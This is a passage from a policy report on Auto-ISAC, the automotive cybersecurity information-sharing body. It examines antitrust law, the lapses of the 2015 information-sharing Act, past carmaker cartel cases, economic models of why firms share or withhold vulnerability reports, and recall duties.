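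Security could suffer in the same way. In the example of the faulty telematics unit, engineers from B and C met to compare ways of blocking an attack. Suppose each had also learned that the other was in no hurry to install the permanent repair. A carmaker that worries about looking slower than its rivals has a reason to pay for overtime. It has less reason to once it knows they are slow too, even if nobody proposes an agreement to delay.

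A related risk is that if every carmaker follows the same best-practice guides, each can do nothing more and still call itself responsible. This is less likely because Auto-ISAC does not enforce its guides. NHTSA has also tried not to give them too much authority. In its 2022 guidance, it changed the order in which it mentioned Auto-ISAC and standards bodies so that readers would not mistake Auto-ISAC for a standards body.

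Defenders of the forum can reasonably reply that carmakers hardly compete on security anyway. A buyer can compare two cars' prices and crash ratings but has no practical way to compare how secure their software is. Yet buyers know so little partly because of confidentiality. Markey and Blumenthal's window label would have given carmakers something to compete over, so people who worry about competition have some reason to support it.

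No antitrust enforcer appears to have accused Auto-ISAC of any of this. The engineers and the German carmakers had agreed to limit competition, which is different from warning a rival about a flaw. The concern is that rivals who meet to discuss flaws might go on to make similar agreements, in meetings that outsiders cannot attend.

### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to four questions:

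- Does antitrust law hold sharing back? The business groups say that fear of liability keeps companies quiet. If so, companies should share less whenever the 2015 Act lapses. Those who worry about competition would want the law to deter some conversations, so they also need to know which ones it deters.
- Is self-interest enough? Auto-ISAC's supporters expect companies to share because they want warnings in return and because one carmaker's disaster could hurt them all. But a company can receive the warnings while contributing little, which economists call free-riding. It also bears only part of the harm that a flaw in its cars does to other people.
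- Does sharing reduce attacks? Both Auto-ISAC's supporters and the business groups assume that it does. If the effect is small, Congress has less reason to grant legal protection, and the public gives up openness and perhaps some competition for very little.
- Do the answers hold for AI? Carmakers often buy the same parts, and they answer to a regulator that can order recalls. AI developers may have less in common with one another. An AI safety incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it, can also happen without any attacker, and it is not obvious that a law written for cyber threats would protect companies that tell each other about it.

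## What antitrust law allows, and what happened when the exemption lapsed

US antitrust law probably allowed nearly all of Auto-ISAC's work even before Congress passed the 2015 Act. The Act made that permission explicit for a defined class of technical information. Congress has since let the Act lapse twice, which provides a little evidence on whether companies stop sharing information when they lose its protection.

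### When an exchange of information breaks the law

The central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts can fine a corporation up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million, according to *Antitrust Law*, Collins's course materials for New York University's law school. Courts can also send people to prison.

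The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Sherman Act, but private parties can also sue if they claim that a violation cost them money, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) explained. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss. A government assurance therefore gives a carmaker only limited protection, because a supplier that lost business after an Auto-ISAC alert could still sue.

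Nearly every business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few practices, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the practice substantially harms competition. The defendants can respond by showing a benefit, such as safer products, but the plaintiff can still win by proving that the defendants could have achieved that benefit with less harm to competition.

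FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* notes that this approach makes outcomes hard for companies to predict, and that a trial may involve examining the whole market in minute detail. Even a company with a good defence may not want to spend years presenting it.

Courts generally apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, and two Supreme Court cases from the 1920s show what they look for. In 1921 the Court ruled against an association of hardwood producers whose members sent in daily reports of individual sales, along with their inventories and price lists, and met to discuss future production. Four years later it ruled in favor of an association of maple flooring manufacturers that also shared price information. That association circulated average costs and summaries of past sales without identifying the companies involved, and its members did not discuss future prices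 at their meetings.

Modern courts consider similar factors. An exchange is riskier if the information is current or about the future, if it is specific to one firm, and if it concerns prices, costs, output or business plans. Secrecy and a market with few sellers also increase the risk.

Several of these points count against an Auto-ISAC alert. It is new, it goes only to members, and those members make nearly all the cars on the road. Rivals may also be able to guess who sent the report. The risk is still low because learning about a flaw in a telematics unit doesn't help a carmaker predict what its rivals will charge next year. Auto-ISAC's main legal task is therefore to keep its members' discussions on cybersecurity.

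### What the government told companies in 2000 and 2014

The Justice Department gave the first official reassurance in October 2000, to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research body for the electricity industry. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange security information, including reports of attacks as they happened, and had asked whether this would raise antitrust problems. The department replied with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

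The department did not object. It reasoned that the programme should not threaten competition if participants limited their exchanges to physical and cyber security and followed the institute's ban on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation.

More than a decade later, lawyers were still warning some companies about sharing information with competitors. On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC tried to settle the matter with a joint policy statement. They wrote that they did not believe antitrust was or should be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their examples of such information included malicious web addresses, the source addresses of hostile emails and the digital fingerprints of harmful files.

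Their reasoning was much the same as in 2000. When the FTC announced the statement, it explained that threat information is usually technical and limited in kind, and very different from current or future prices, output or business plans. *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014), from the law firm Cadwalader, told clients that competitors could share legitimate threat information if they had safeguards to limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information.

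Auto-ISAC's members also share descriptions of flaws in products already on the market, which reveal more about a rival's business than a malicious web address does. The agencies' reasoning still applies because these descriptions are technical and have little to do with price, but carmakers need the safeguards more.

The department applied the statement in October 2014, when it told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a planned platform on which members would share reports of attacks. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies' Joint Policy Statements* (2014) described the rule-of-reason test the agencies had promised to use. They would consider whether the sharing made networks more secure and efficient, what kind of information companies exchanged, and whether the exchange was likely to harm competition.

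The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn the 2000 letter or the 2014 statement. *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (Braverman, 2014) reported that the letter's analysis was still current, as did the law firm Hunton that year. In 2025, lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, were still referring companies to the 2014 statement.

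But both have limits. The letter dealt with one institute's plan, so others can use its reasoning but are not protected by it. The 2014 statement has no force in a private lawsuit, and Braverman warned that it did not reduce liability under privacy laws. The statement's general approach also relied on the agencies' guidelines for collaboration among competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024.

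The FTC has acknowledged that the withdrawal left companies without guidance. On 23 February 2026, it and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, suggested information exchanges as a possible subject. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Losing the old guidelines leaves cautious company lawyers with less to cite, but it probably makes little difference to the sharing of threat information, because the courts distinguished prices from less sensitive facts long before the agencies wrote the guidelines.

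### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act became law on 18 December 2015. The carmakers had already incorporated Auto-ISAC under the older guidance, but its members have done nearly all their sharing under the Act.

Under the Act, companies can exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures to prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat without breaking federal or state antitrust law, as Brad Karp, chairman of the law firm Paul Weiss, explained soon after it passed. A separate provision requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing that followed the Act's rules. The government's 2016 guidance confirmed that this covers sharing through an ISAC. Prompt dismissal may matter more to companies than the exemption, because it spares them the long trial they fear under the rule of reason.

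A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- someone probing a system for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself, including unusual activity that suggests one exists
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- an attacker's remote control of a compromised system
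- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of stolen data
- any other attribute of a threat, unless some other law forbids disclosing it

A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability when applied to an information system. The narrower network block that manufacturer C suggested in the invented example of the faulty telematics unit would qualify, but a counterattack that damaged somebody else's computers would not.

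Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. A carmaker sharing data from a hacked car, for instance, might have to delete the owner's name.

The Act does not mention cars. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that the Act's definitions do not explicitly cover operational technology, meaning computers connected to physical equipment, which arguably includes a car's brake controller. This gap is probably not serious for Auto-ISAC, because the 2016 guidance, as Karp summarised it, included two examples close to a carmaker's situation: a software publisher reporting a vulnerability in its own product, and a researcher reporting a way into an industrial control system.

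Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section, the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising or boycotting. It also does not permit exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The table applies these rules to remarks that engineers might make about the faulty telematics unit. The answers are an interpretation of the Act, since no court appears to have ruled on such a conversation.

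| An engineer's remark to rivals | Does the Act protect it? |
|---|---|
| The unit accepts updates without checking who sent them | Yes. This describes a vulnerability |
| Blocking this one connection stops the attack and leaves crash calls working | Yes. This describes a defensive measure |
| We won't install the permanent repair until spring | Unclear. The date could help others manage the threat, but it is also a business plan |
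| We're putting the same unit in a model we launch in two years | Almost certainly not. This reveals a future product |
| The supplier is charging us this much for the repair | No. This is cost information |
| None of us should buy from that supplier again | No. This proposes a boycott |

Repair dates are the hardest case. Carmakers have a fair reason to discuss them, because if B releases its repair while C is still working on its own, attackers can study B's new software to find the flaw and then use it against C's cars. But each company could also learn from the discussion that its rival isn't hurrying. Each carmaker could instead give its date to Auto-ISAC's staff, who could propose a common publication date without revealing anyone's schedule.

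Several other risks remain even when the Act is in force. It does not override contracts or trade secret rights, so manufacturer A would still need permission to reveal technical details that its supplier's contract protects. This is why Auto-ISAC's lawyers drafted a release document in 2022, when the Act was already six years old.

Legal privilege is another weak point. A company that sends its lawyers' analysis of a flaw to the federal government can still keep that analysis out of court, but Karp noted that the Act has no matching rule for sharing with other companies. Members would be wise to send Auto-ISAC their engineers' findings without the lawyers' analysis.

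The Act doesn't excuse anyone from reporting to regulators either.

### Auto-ISAC's own precautions

The antitrust warning at Auto-ISAC's meetings covers more than prices and product plans. Under the version in Auto-ISAC's *Monthly Virtual Community Call* (2023), members commit to comply with both EU and US antitrust law and must not discuss anything their company considers commercially sensitive or confidential. If someone does, the organisers will have to end the meeting quickly.

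Taken literally, this would stop members from doing much of what they joined to do, because most companies consider an unrepaired vulnerability confidential. Members presumably understand it as a ban on sharing commercial secrets. Its two examples, pricing and future product plans, closely match the subjects the Electric Power Research Institute banned in 2000.

Other parts of Auto-ISAC's design also reduce the antitrust risk, whether or not it adopted them for that purpose. Its staff act as a neutral intermediary and keep most senders anonymous, much as the flooring makers' association withheld its members' identities. Its voluntary best-practice guides leave each carmaker free to exceed their recommendations.

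Auto-ISAC does not appear to have published its bylaws, its membership agreement, a full antitrust policy, the release document or the minutes of its working groups. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lawyer sits in on the Product Working Group, or whether anyone has ever had to end a meeting. Auto-ISAC also does not appear to have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter of its own. It may have seen no need for one once the Act passed.

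### How carmakers got into trouble over exhaust fumes

Carmakers have got into serious antitrust trouble over technical cooperation at least twice, both times involving pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. The department alleged that they had also agreed to install the equipment only when all of them were ready, and so had delayed devices that some could have fitted sooner.

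The carmakers settled that autumn without a trial, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. They admitted nothing in the consent decree, but it barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential information about those controls.

The European Commission did reach that decision in its own case, on 8 July 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that the others would not clean their exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although all had the technology to do so.

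The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel that concerned only technical development, with no price fixing or dividing up of customers.

The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardise the opening for refilling the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and develop dosing software together. None of this limited how well any company's cars could clean their exhaust.

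That distinction applies fairly well to security. Warning a rival about a flaw helps it improve its cars and doesn't limit anyone. If carmakers agreed on how many years to supply security updates, and none planned to offer more, that would be much closer to agreeing on tank sizes. Both conversations would be equally technical, so an engineer might not notice moving from one to the other.

### EU competition law

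EU law matters to Auto-ISAC because it has European members and an office in Stuttgart. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. A single meeting can be enough to break this rule. If a company reveals its plans to a rival, the authorities may presume that the rival used them unless it openly objected or reported the disclosure, so ending the meeting at once is sensible advice. Article 101 allows cooperation that brings technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the companies restrict competition no more than necessary. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, encourages companies to exchange threat information but contains no antitrust exemption like the American one. Auto-ISAC has still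 expanded in Europe, so carmakers can evidently cooperate without an exemption. The comparison with America is imperfect, however, because European claimants can't collect triple damages.

### The lapses and the fight over renewal

Congress originally gave the 2015 Act ten years. It has since extended the Act three times through funding bills, twice after letting it expire.

| Dates | Status of the 2015 Act |
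|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed for three days |
| 3 February to 11 December 2026 | In force under the second extension, then the third |

Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of the gaps and attributes them to guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency. The dates are consistent with the two renewals that the legal blog Inside Privacy reported. The second extension ran only to 30 September 2026, and the third extended the law to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

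Lawyers may still disagree about whether the gaps legally exist. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, described the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. If so, companies are protected for information they shared during the gaps. But they could not have counted on that at the time, so the lapses are still a fair test of how companies behave without protection.

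The renewal was still unresolved in late November 2026. The House of Representatives had passed a defence bill on 22 July that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate's version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, was still insisting on his free-speech provision, which would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, had proposed a ten-year extension without changes, and Starks reported that the Trump administration's senior cyber officials also wanted a straightforward extension.

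Paul and Peters have discussed the speech provision several times without making progress, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The October report suggested that the next Congress might have to deal with it. The Act will lapse for a third time after 11 December unless the negotiators on the defence bill settle the matter or Congress passes another extension.

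### Did companies stop sharing?

Supporters of renewal have predicted serious damage. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) calls the Act a foundation of cooperation between government and industry on cyber defence. The Congressional Research Service went further, suggesting that companies' ability to exchange threat information, and even the market for cybersecurity services, "may collapse" if the Act expired. This version of its briefing dates from May 2026, after two lapses in which neither had collapsed. The prediction looks too strong, though a permanent expiry might do more damage than the lapses did.

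The person best placed to judge the effect is probably Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, which security companies use to share intelligence. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

Daniel's view deserves attention partly because he supports renewal and so had good reason to report a collapse in sharing if he had seen one. But his members are not typical, because the alliance requires them to contribute and they sell security for a living. A carmaker can keep quiet about an embarrassing flaw. His remark about newcomers was also tentative, and organisations that never started sharing are hard to count.

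Lawyers' advice during the first lapse suggests that sharing might have slowed but not stopped. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) urged companies to review their arrangements immediately and decide whether they could continue. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* said sharing was still permissible but advised companies to involve their lawyers and write down their reasons.

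A former senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency expected no immediate disruption, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk, but did expect people to consult their company's lawyers before sharing news of a new incident. Business groups fear this delay. Nobody appears to have measured whether warnings went out more slowly in October 2025 than in September.

The government's own sharing platform stayed open, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) had reported it would. This is weak evidence of what companies did, because most of the platform's indicators come from government agencies.

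There are also good reasons to expect little change in so short a time, even if the Act matters a great deal:

- Companies had every reason to expect a renewal, because both parties supported one. Few would dismantle a working arrangement over what looked like a temporary problem.
- The Act continued to protect anything they had shared before it expired.
- The 2014 statement was still available, so the antitrust risk probably rose less than other legal risks did.
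- The second lapse began on a Saturday and ended on the following Tuesday. It can hardly have affected anyone's habits.

The first lapse also coincided with a federal shutdown, and Daniel said the cybersecurity agency had issued fewer alerts over the past year, which he blamed on cuts to staff and funding. If companies had received less information in those months, it would have been hard to know whether the lapse was responsible.

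The lapses are an even poorer test of antitrust law in particular, because companies simultaneously lost the antitrust exemption, the protection from other lawsuits and the guarantee that the government would keep their reports from public disclosure. A sharp fall in sharing would not have shown which loss caused it. Sharing apparently did not fall, which is more informative because it suggests that established sharers could manage for six weeks without any of the three.

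Legal fears may matter more to organisations that are still deciding whether to share. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that experts see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. This is only expert opinion, but it fits Daniel's suspicion about newcomers. Most of Auto-ISAC's members joined while the Act was securely in force, so their current behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would have joined without it.

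Auto-ISAC could provide better evidence by comparing the number of vulnerability reports its members submitted in October 2025 with the number from a year earlier, and by checking how long each company took to submit them. It does not appear to have published such figures.

For an established forum like Auto-ISAC, antitrust law is probably a modest obstacle. Nobody appears to have brought an antitrust case in the United States over sharing cyber threat information, with or without the Act. In 2016, when the Act was new, Karp doubted that it would fundamentally change matters. An antitrust exemption does not reduce the competitive and reputational risks of companies revealing their own vulnerabilities. Karp warned companies about these risks, which he said would be far greater if rivals and customers found out.

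## Why a manufacturer would share or stay silent

A carmaker that warns its rivals about a flaw bears the cost, while the rivals get most of the benefit. It might keep quiet for that reason even if sharing carried no legal risk. Economists began studying this problem soon after the first ISACs opened, and their models help explain what an ISAC must offer its members to get them to contribute.

### The economic models

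*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Spending more makes a break-in less likely, and a break-in costs the firm a fixed sum. Without sharing, each firm keeps spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. If the firms share information, each also learns some of what the other has found out, for free.

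Each firm then spends less on security, because it can reach its old level of protection more cheaply. Security at the two firms may rise or fall, depending on whether what they learn outweighs what they cut. Both are better off financially as long as both keep to the arrangement. But each would do better still by taking the other's information and sharing none of its own, and if both try this, neither learns anything. Gordon and colleagues concluded that firms need some further incentive to share.

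The model leaves out competition for customers, so a firm doesn't gain sales when the other firm is hacked or lose sales by admitting to a flaw of its own.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models competition between two companies that sell similar products. They decide how much to invest in security technology and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can drive customers away if news of a company's security problems leaks. But it also makes the products safer and so more attractive, which lets both companies charge more.

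Gal-Or and Ghose's main result is that sharing is worth more in more competitive industries. When customers can easily switch between two products, the companies undercut each other heavily, so they gain more from anything that eases the pressure on prices. Gal-Or and Ghose also found that larger firms benefit more, and that sharing and investment reinforce each other. If one company does more of either, the other has reason to do more too.

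So the two papers disagree about spending. In the first, information from a rival replaces some of a firm's own security work, while in the second it makes further work more profitable. The first seems more realistic for cars, because the second relies on customers noticing better security and paying for it, and car buyers can hardly compare the security of two models. People in the industry told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that carmakers may be unable to pass the cost of security on to buyers the way they can with convenience features (*Vehicle Cybersecurity*, 2016).

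Gal-Or and Ghose also compared what companies choose independently with what an ISAC would choose for them to maximize either industry profits or the benefit to society. Auto-ISAC, however, can't order a member to share anything.

A later model, by Liu, Ji and Mookerjee in *Knowledge Sharing and Investment Decisions in Information Security* (2011), suggests that firms' willingness to share depends largely on what the attacker wants. If stolen data is valuable only when the attacker has broken into both firms, each firm protects itself by helping the other, so they share without prompting. If breaking into either firm is enough, they face a prisoner's dilemma: both would gain from sharing, but neither shares. Cars are mostly closer to the second case. An extortionist needs only one vulnerable manufacturer, and a company that helps its rivals improve may make its own cars the easiest target.

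All three papers are mathematical exercises that show which incentives could matter, but none measured what members of a real ISAC did.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a carmaker has found a flaw in a part and is deciding whether to tell one rival. All the figures here are invented.

An attack through the flaw would cost the rival $100 million. There is a 60% chance that the rival's cars have the flaw and, if they do, a 10% chance of an attack. A warning that let the rival remove the danger would therefore save it $6 million on average (0.6 × 0.1 × $100 million).

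The carmaker that found the flaw gets none of that money. But an attack on the rival would also frighten some of the first carmaker's customers. If the first carmaker would lose a tenth as much as the rival, preventing the attack is worth $0.6 million to it on average. If disclosure would cost it $1 million in legal work and embarrassment, it stays silent, although the two companies together would be $5.6 million better off if it disclosed the flaw. If anonymity cuts the cost to $0.3 million, it shares.

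In general, a company that cares only about its own profits will share when

chance that the rival has the flaw × chance of attack × rival's loss × fraction that spills over > cost of disclosure.

The table shows how easily the answer changes.

| Situation | Value to the sharer | Cost of disclosure | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, sender named | $0.6 million | $1 million | Stays silent |
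| One rival, sender anonymous | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | Shares |
| Three such rivals, sender named | $1.8 million | $1 million | Shares |
| One rival, sender anonymous, but only a 5% chance that the rival has the flaw | $0.05 million | $0.3 million | Stays silent |
| One rival, sender anonymous, but the sharer would win customers worth 6% of the rival's loss | $0.24 million | $0.3 million | Stays silent |

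The case with three rivals shows an advantage of a central body, which is that one report can reach many companies. The case assumes that telling three rivals costs no more than telling one, which is probably optimistic because each extra recipient could leak the information. The last row adds competition, which Gordon and colleagues left out. A manufacturer may hope to win a hacked rival's customers, and that can cancel out much of its reason to help.

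### Repeated dealing and exclusion from the club

Carmakers deal with one another for decades, so if a company withholds information from the others today, they may do the same to it later. Even a small chance of that can outweigh the drawbacks of sharing.

Suppose two carmakers each find one such flaw a year, and disclosure costs $1 million each time. If both share, each receives a warning worth $6 million, gains $0.6 million by protecting the other, and pays $1 million, for a net gain of $5.6 million a year. A carmaker that receives warnings but shares none keeps the full $6 million, or $0.4 million more. If its rival notices and never shares again, it gives up $5.6 million in every later year to gain that $0.4 million once. Staying silent is then more profitable only if the carmaker values a dollar next year at less than about seven cents today.

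An ISAC can make the same threat for all its members by expelling those who never contribute. With these figures, the threat would work even if a silent member had only a 1% chance each year of being caught and expelled, assuming the member discounts future money at 10% a year.

Auto-ISAC doesn't appear to have a published rule requiring members to submit anything. A member that pays its dues can apparently read the alerts indefinitely without contributing one. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members, which are security companies, to contribute. Auto-ISAC would find such a rule harder to apply, because a carmaker that submits nothing may have found nothing, and a quota might lead members to fill the portal with trivial reports.

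Anonymity makes sharing less risky, but it also makes the problem worse. Members can't see who contributes, so they can't reward those who share or shame those who don't. Auto-ISAC's staff may be able to tell, but nothing published suggests that they keep track.

Reciprocity probably works better in the working groups, where the same engineers meet repeatedly and can remember who helped them. It was also easier to develop when the group was small, because few engineers can know their counterparts at 80 companies equally well. Representatives of a founding trade association told GAO that Auto-ISAC would at first admit only carmakers, so that these "highly competitive" companies could get used to it and build trust.

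### What a carmaker gains by sharing

The strongest reason to share is that carmakers buy from the same suppliers. A flaw that one company finds is therefore more likely to affect its rivals, which makes a warning more valuable to them. Sharing can also help the company that gives the warning, because a supplier will find it harder to put off four customers asking for the same repair than one.

The spillover in the calculation is damage to the whole industry's reputation. The 10% figure is invented, but such spillovers do happen to carmakers. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, found that the 2015 scandal over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests reduced the American sales of other German carmakers. Those companies won some customers who abandoned Volkswagen, but the harm to their shared reputation outweighed the gain. A cyberattack on one brand could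 hurt others in a similar way, although buyers might blame only the company that was attacked.

Auto-ISAC advertises access to other companies' reports as the benefit of membership. On its membership page, it tells prospective members that "An attack on one is an attack on all", and it promises them real-time intelligence reports, live interaction with other members, and early access to its best-practice guides. New members give similar reasons for joining, though a company that mainly wanted to receive information would be unlikely to admit it in a press release. Volvo Cars, which joined in July 2016, called membership "paramount" because Auto-ISAC would be the central organisation for analysing and sharing threats, according to Auto-ISAC (2016). When Torc Robotics (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, joined ten years later, it said it would collaborate with carmakers, suppliers and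 commercial vehicle companies as it prepared its trucks for commercial use.

Regulators have also pushed carmakers towards sharing. NHTSA sent formal letters urging carmakers' executives to form an ISAC, according to GAO, and NHTSA's later guidance recommended taking part. A carmaker accused of neglecting security can point to its membership as evidence that it followed official advice.

However, members get access and official approval whether or not they submit anything. These benefits explain why nearly every carmaker joined much better than why any of them would report a flaw. The only other incentives to report are the industry's reputation, pressure on shared suppliers and the hope of favours in return.

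They are more likely to be enough for some kinds of information than for others. If criminals break into a carmaker's office network, a warning is likely to help rivals, which probably run the same software. The attack also reveals little about the carmaker's vehicles. Upstream, a company that sells security monitoring to the car industry, found that ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until it pays) accounted for 44% of publicly reported incidents in the sector in 2025, according to Auto-ISAC's *CYBERSECURITY IS DYNAMIC SO LEARNING NEVER STOPS IN OUR AUTO COMMUNITY*. A carmaker risks far more by reporting a flaw in its own brakes. An ISAC could therefore share many useful warnings while receiving little information about the flaws that matter most for safety.

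### What keeps a carmaker quiet

A carmaker that admits to a flaw may have to defend itself in court even if nobody has been hurt. In August 2015, a few weeks after the Jeep hack became public, Jeep owners sued Fiat Chrysler and the radio supplier Harman. They argued that they had overpaid for vehicles with security flaws, although nobody had hacked their own cars. The companies won, but it took until July 2022 for a federal appeals court to uphold the dismissal of the case, *Flynn v. FCA US*.

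The 2015 Act protects a company from being sued for sharing information, but it doesn't stop customers from suing over the flaw itself. Because the customers' lawyers might then demand the company's Auto-ISAC report as evidence of what it knew and when, a careful company lawyer would prefer that the company report little or nothing.

Loss of reputation is harder to estimate. Sharing anonymously can hide a company's identity from rivals, though this may fail when only one carmaker uses the part. News can also leak to customers, investors or the press, and a supplier may lose future contracts if its customers learn that its software was carelessly written.

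The most specific deterrent is the duty to recall unsafe vehicles. Under NHTSA's regulations, a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of determining that it is safety-related. It must also notify owners and repair the vehicles for free. If the faulty part went into vehicles from more than one manufacturer, the supplier must file a report as well.

A company can't put off the reporting deadline by avoiding a formal decision that a defect exists. In a 1983 case against General Motors, a federal court held that the duty to report applies once a manufacturer determined, or should have determined, that its vehicles had a safety defect. Lawyers therefore have to consider what the company's engineers already know, as well as any formal decision. Late reports are expensive. GM paid $35 million in 2014 for its delay over faulty ignition switches. In July 2015, only days after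 it recalled the Jeeps, Fiat Chrysler agreed to a $105 million penalty over its handling of earlier recalls.

The difficulty is to know when a vulnerability counts as a safety defect. Every complex product has some vulnerabilities, and nobody thinks each one calls for a recall. In March 2016, NHTSA was still working on guidance about where to draw the line, according to GAO. A draft it published the next month proposed to consider:

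- how long ago someone discovered the vulnerability
- how much expertise an attacker would need
- whether knowledge of the underlying system was public or restricted
- how wide a window of opportunity the attacker would have
- what equipment the attack required

Some of these factors could discourage sharing. An alert dates the discovery of a flaw and spreads knowledge of the system to more people. Both would be inconvenient for a carmaker that wanted to treat the flaw as minor.

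The duty affects the sender and the recipients of an alert differently. In the invented example of the faulty telematics unit, manufacturer A's engineers already knew that an attacker could install software over the cellular network. If that counted as a safety defect, A had to tell NHTSA whether or not it told its rivals. But a submission to Auto-ISAC would create a record, and if A called the flaw severe in that submission but took two months to file a recall, it would have trouble explaining the delay. A's lawyers would probably want to decide whether a recall was needed before A submitted the report. Auto-ISAC might then hear of the most dangerous flaws only shortly before the public does.

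The alert helped manufacturer B but also burdened it. Before it arrived, B could truthfully say it knew nothing about the problem. Afterwards B had to investigate, and it ended up with a recall that it might otherwise have avoided for months or years. A carmaker's lawyers might sometimes prefer not to receive a rival's warning, though its engineers, and certainly its customers, would want it. The economic models leave out this reluctance because they assume that every company wants its rivals' warnings.

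B's recall could then lead NHTSA to A, because the agency can ask the supplier who else bought the unit. A carmaker that still hopes to avoid a recall therefore has reason not to alert anyone who might file one first.

Even so, the recall duty is a weaker reason for silence than it looks. The penalties apply to companies that know about a defect and hide it, so a carmaker that knows of a serious flaw risks them whether or not it tells its rivals. Its employees may also report the flaw. Since December 2015, US law has allowed NHTSA to pay whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and in 2021 the agency awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. The duty probably discourages sharing most for flaws of moderate severity, which a company could defend as minor but would rather not have to.

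### NHTSA's inquiry into the Jeep's radio supplier

One company's disclosure can affect others. After the Jeep recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the radios that Harman had sold to other carmakers. Harman soon said that its other systems did not have the flaw, and no other carmaker appears to have recalled vehicles over it.

Harman's other customers had good reason to want an answer, but it was hard to get one by themselves. They would not have known how closely their radios resembled the Jeep's. Harman knew, but any supplier in its position has a strong interest in saying that the problem is limited to one customer. Fiat Chrysler knew about its own radios but had little to gain by helping its rivals investigate theirs. NHTSA could settle the question because it had the power to demand information from all of these companies.

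The case also shows why a carmaker might not bother to warn anyone. If Fiat Chrysler had told Harman's other customers when it first learned of a potential vulnerability, eighteen months before the recall, the warning probably wouldn't have helped them, because their radios seem to have been different. The chance that a rival had the flaw, one of the terms in the calculation above, was close to zero even though the rivals shared a supplier. But nobody outside Harman could have known that in advance, and if the part had been more standardised, rivals might have had the same flaw.

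Warning those customers would also have been awkward for Fiat Chrysler itself. If one of them had found the flaw in its own cars and recalled them in 2014, NHTSA could have traced the flaw through Harman to the Jeep. That might have brought Fiat Chrysler's recall forward by a year, which would have been good for Jeep owners but expensive for the company at a time when it may still have hoped the problem was small.

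Harman has since joined Auto-ISAC and was on its September 2023 roster. If a similar flaw appeared today, Harman could tell every affected member within days and reassure the rest. Members would still have to take the supplier's word for which products were safe, or do their own testing, because Auto-ISAC can't compel anyone to answer.

### What people in the industry told GAO

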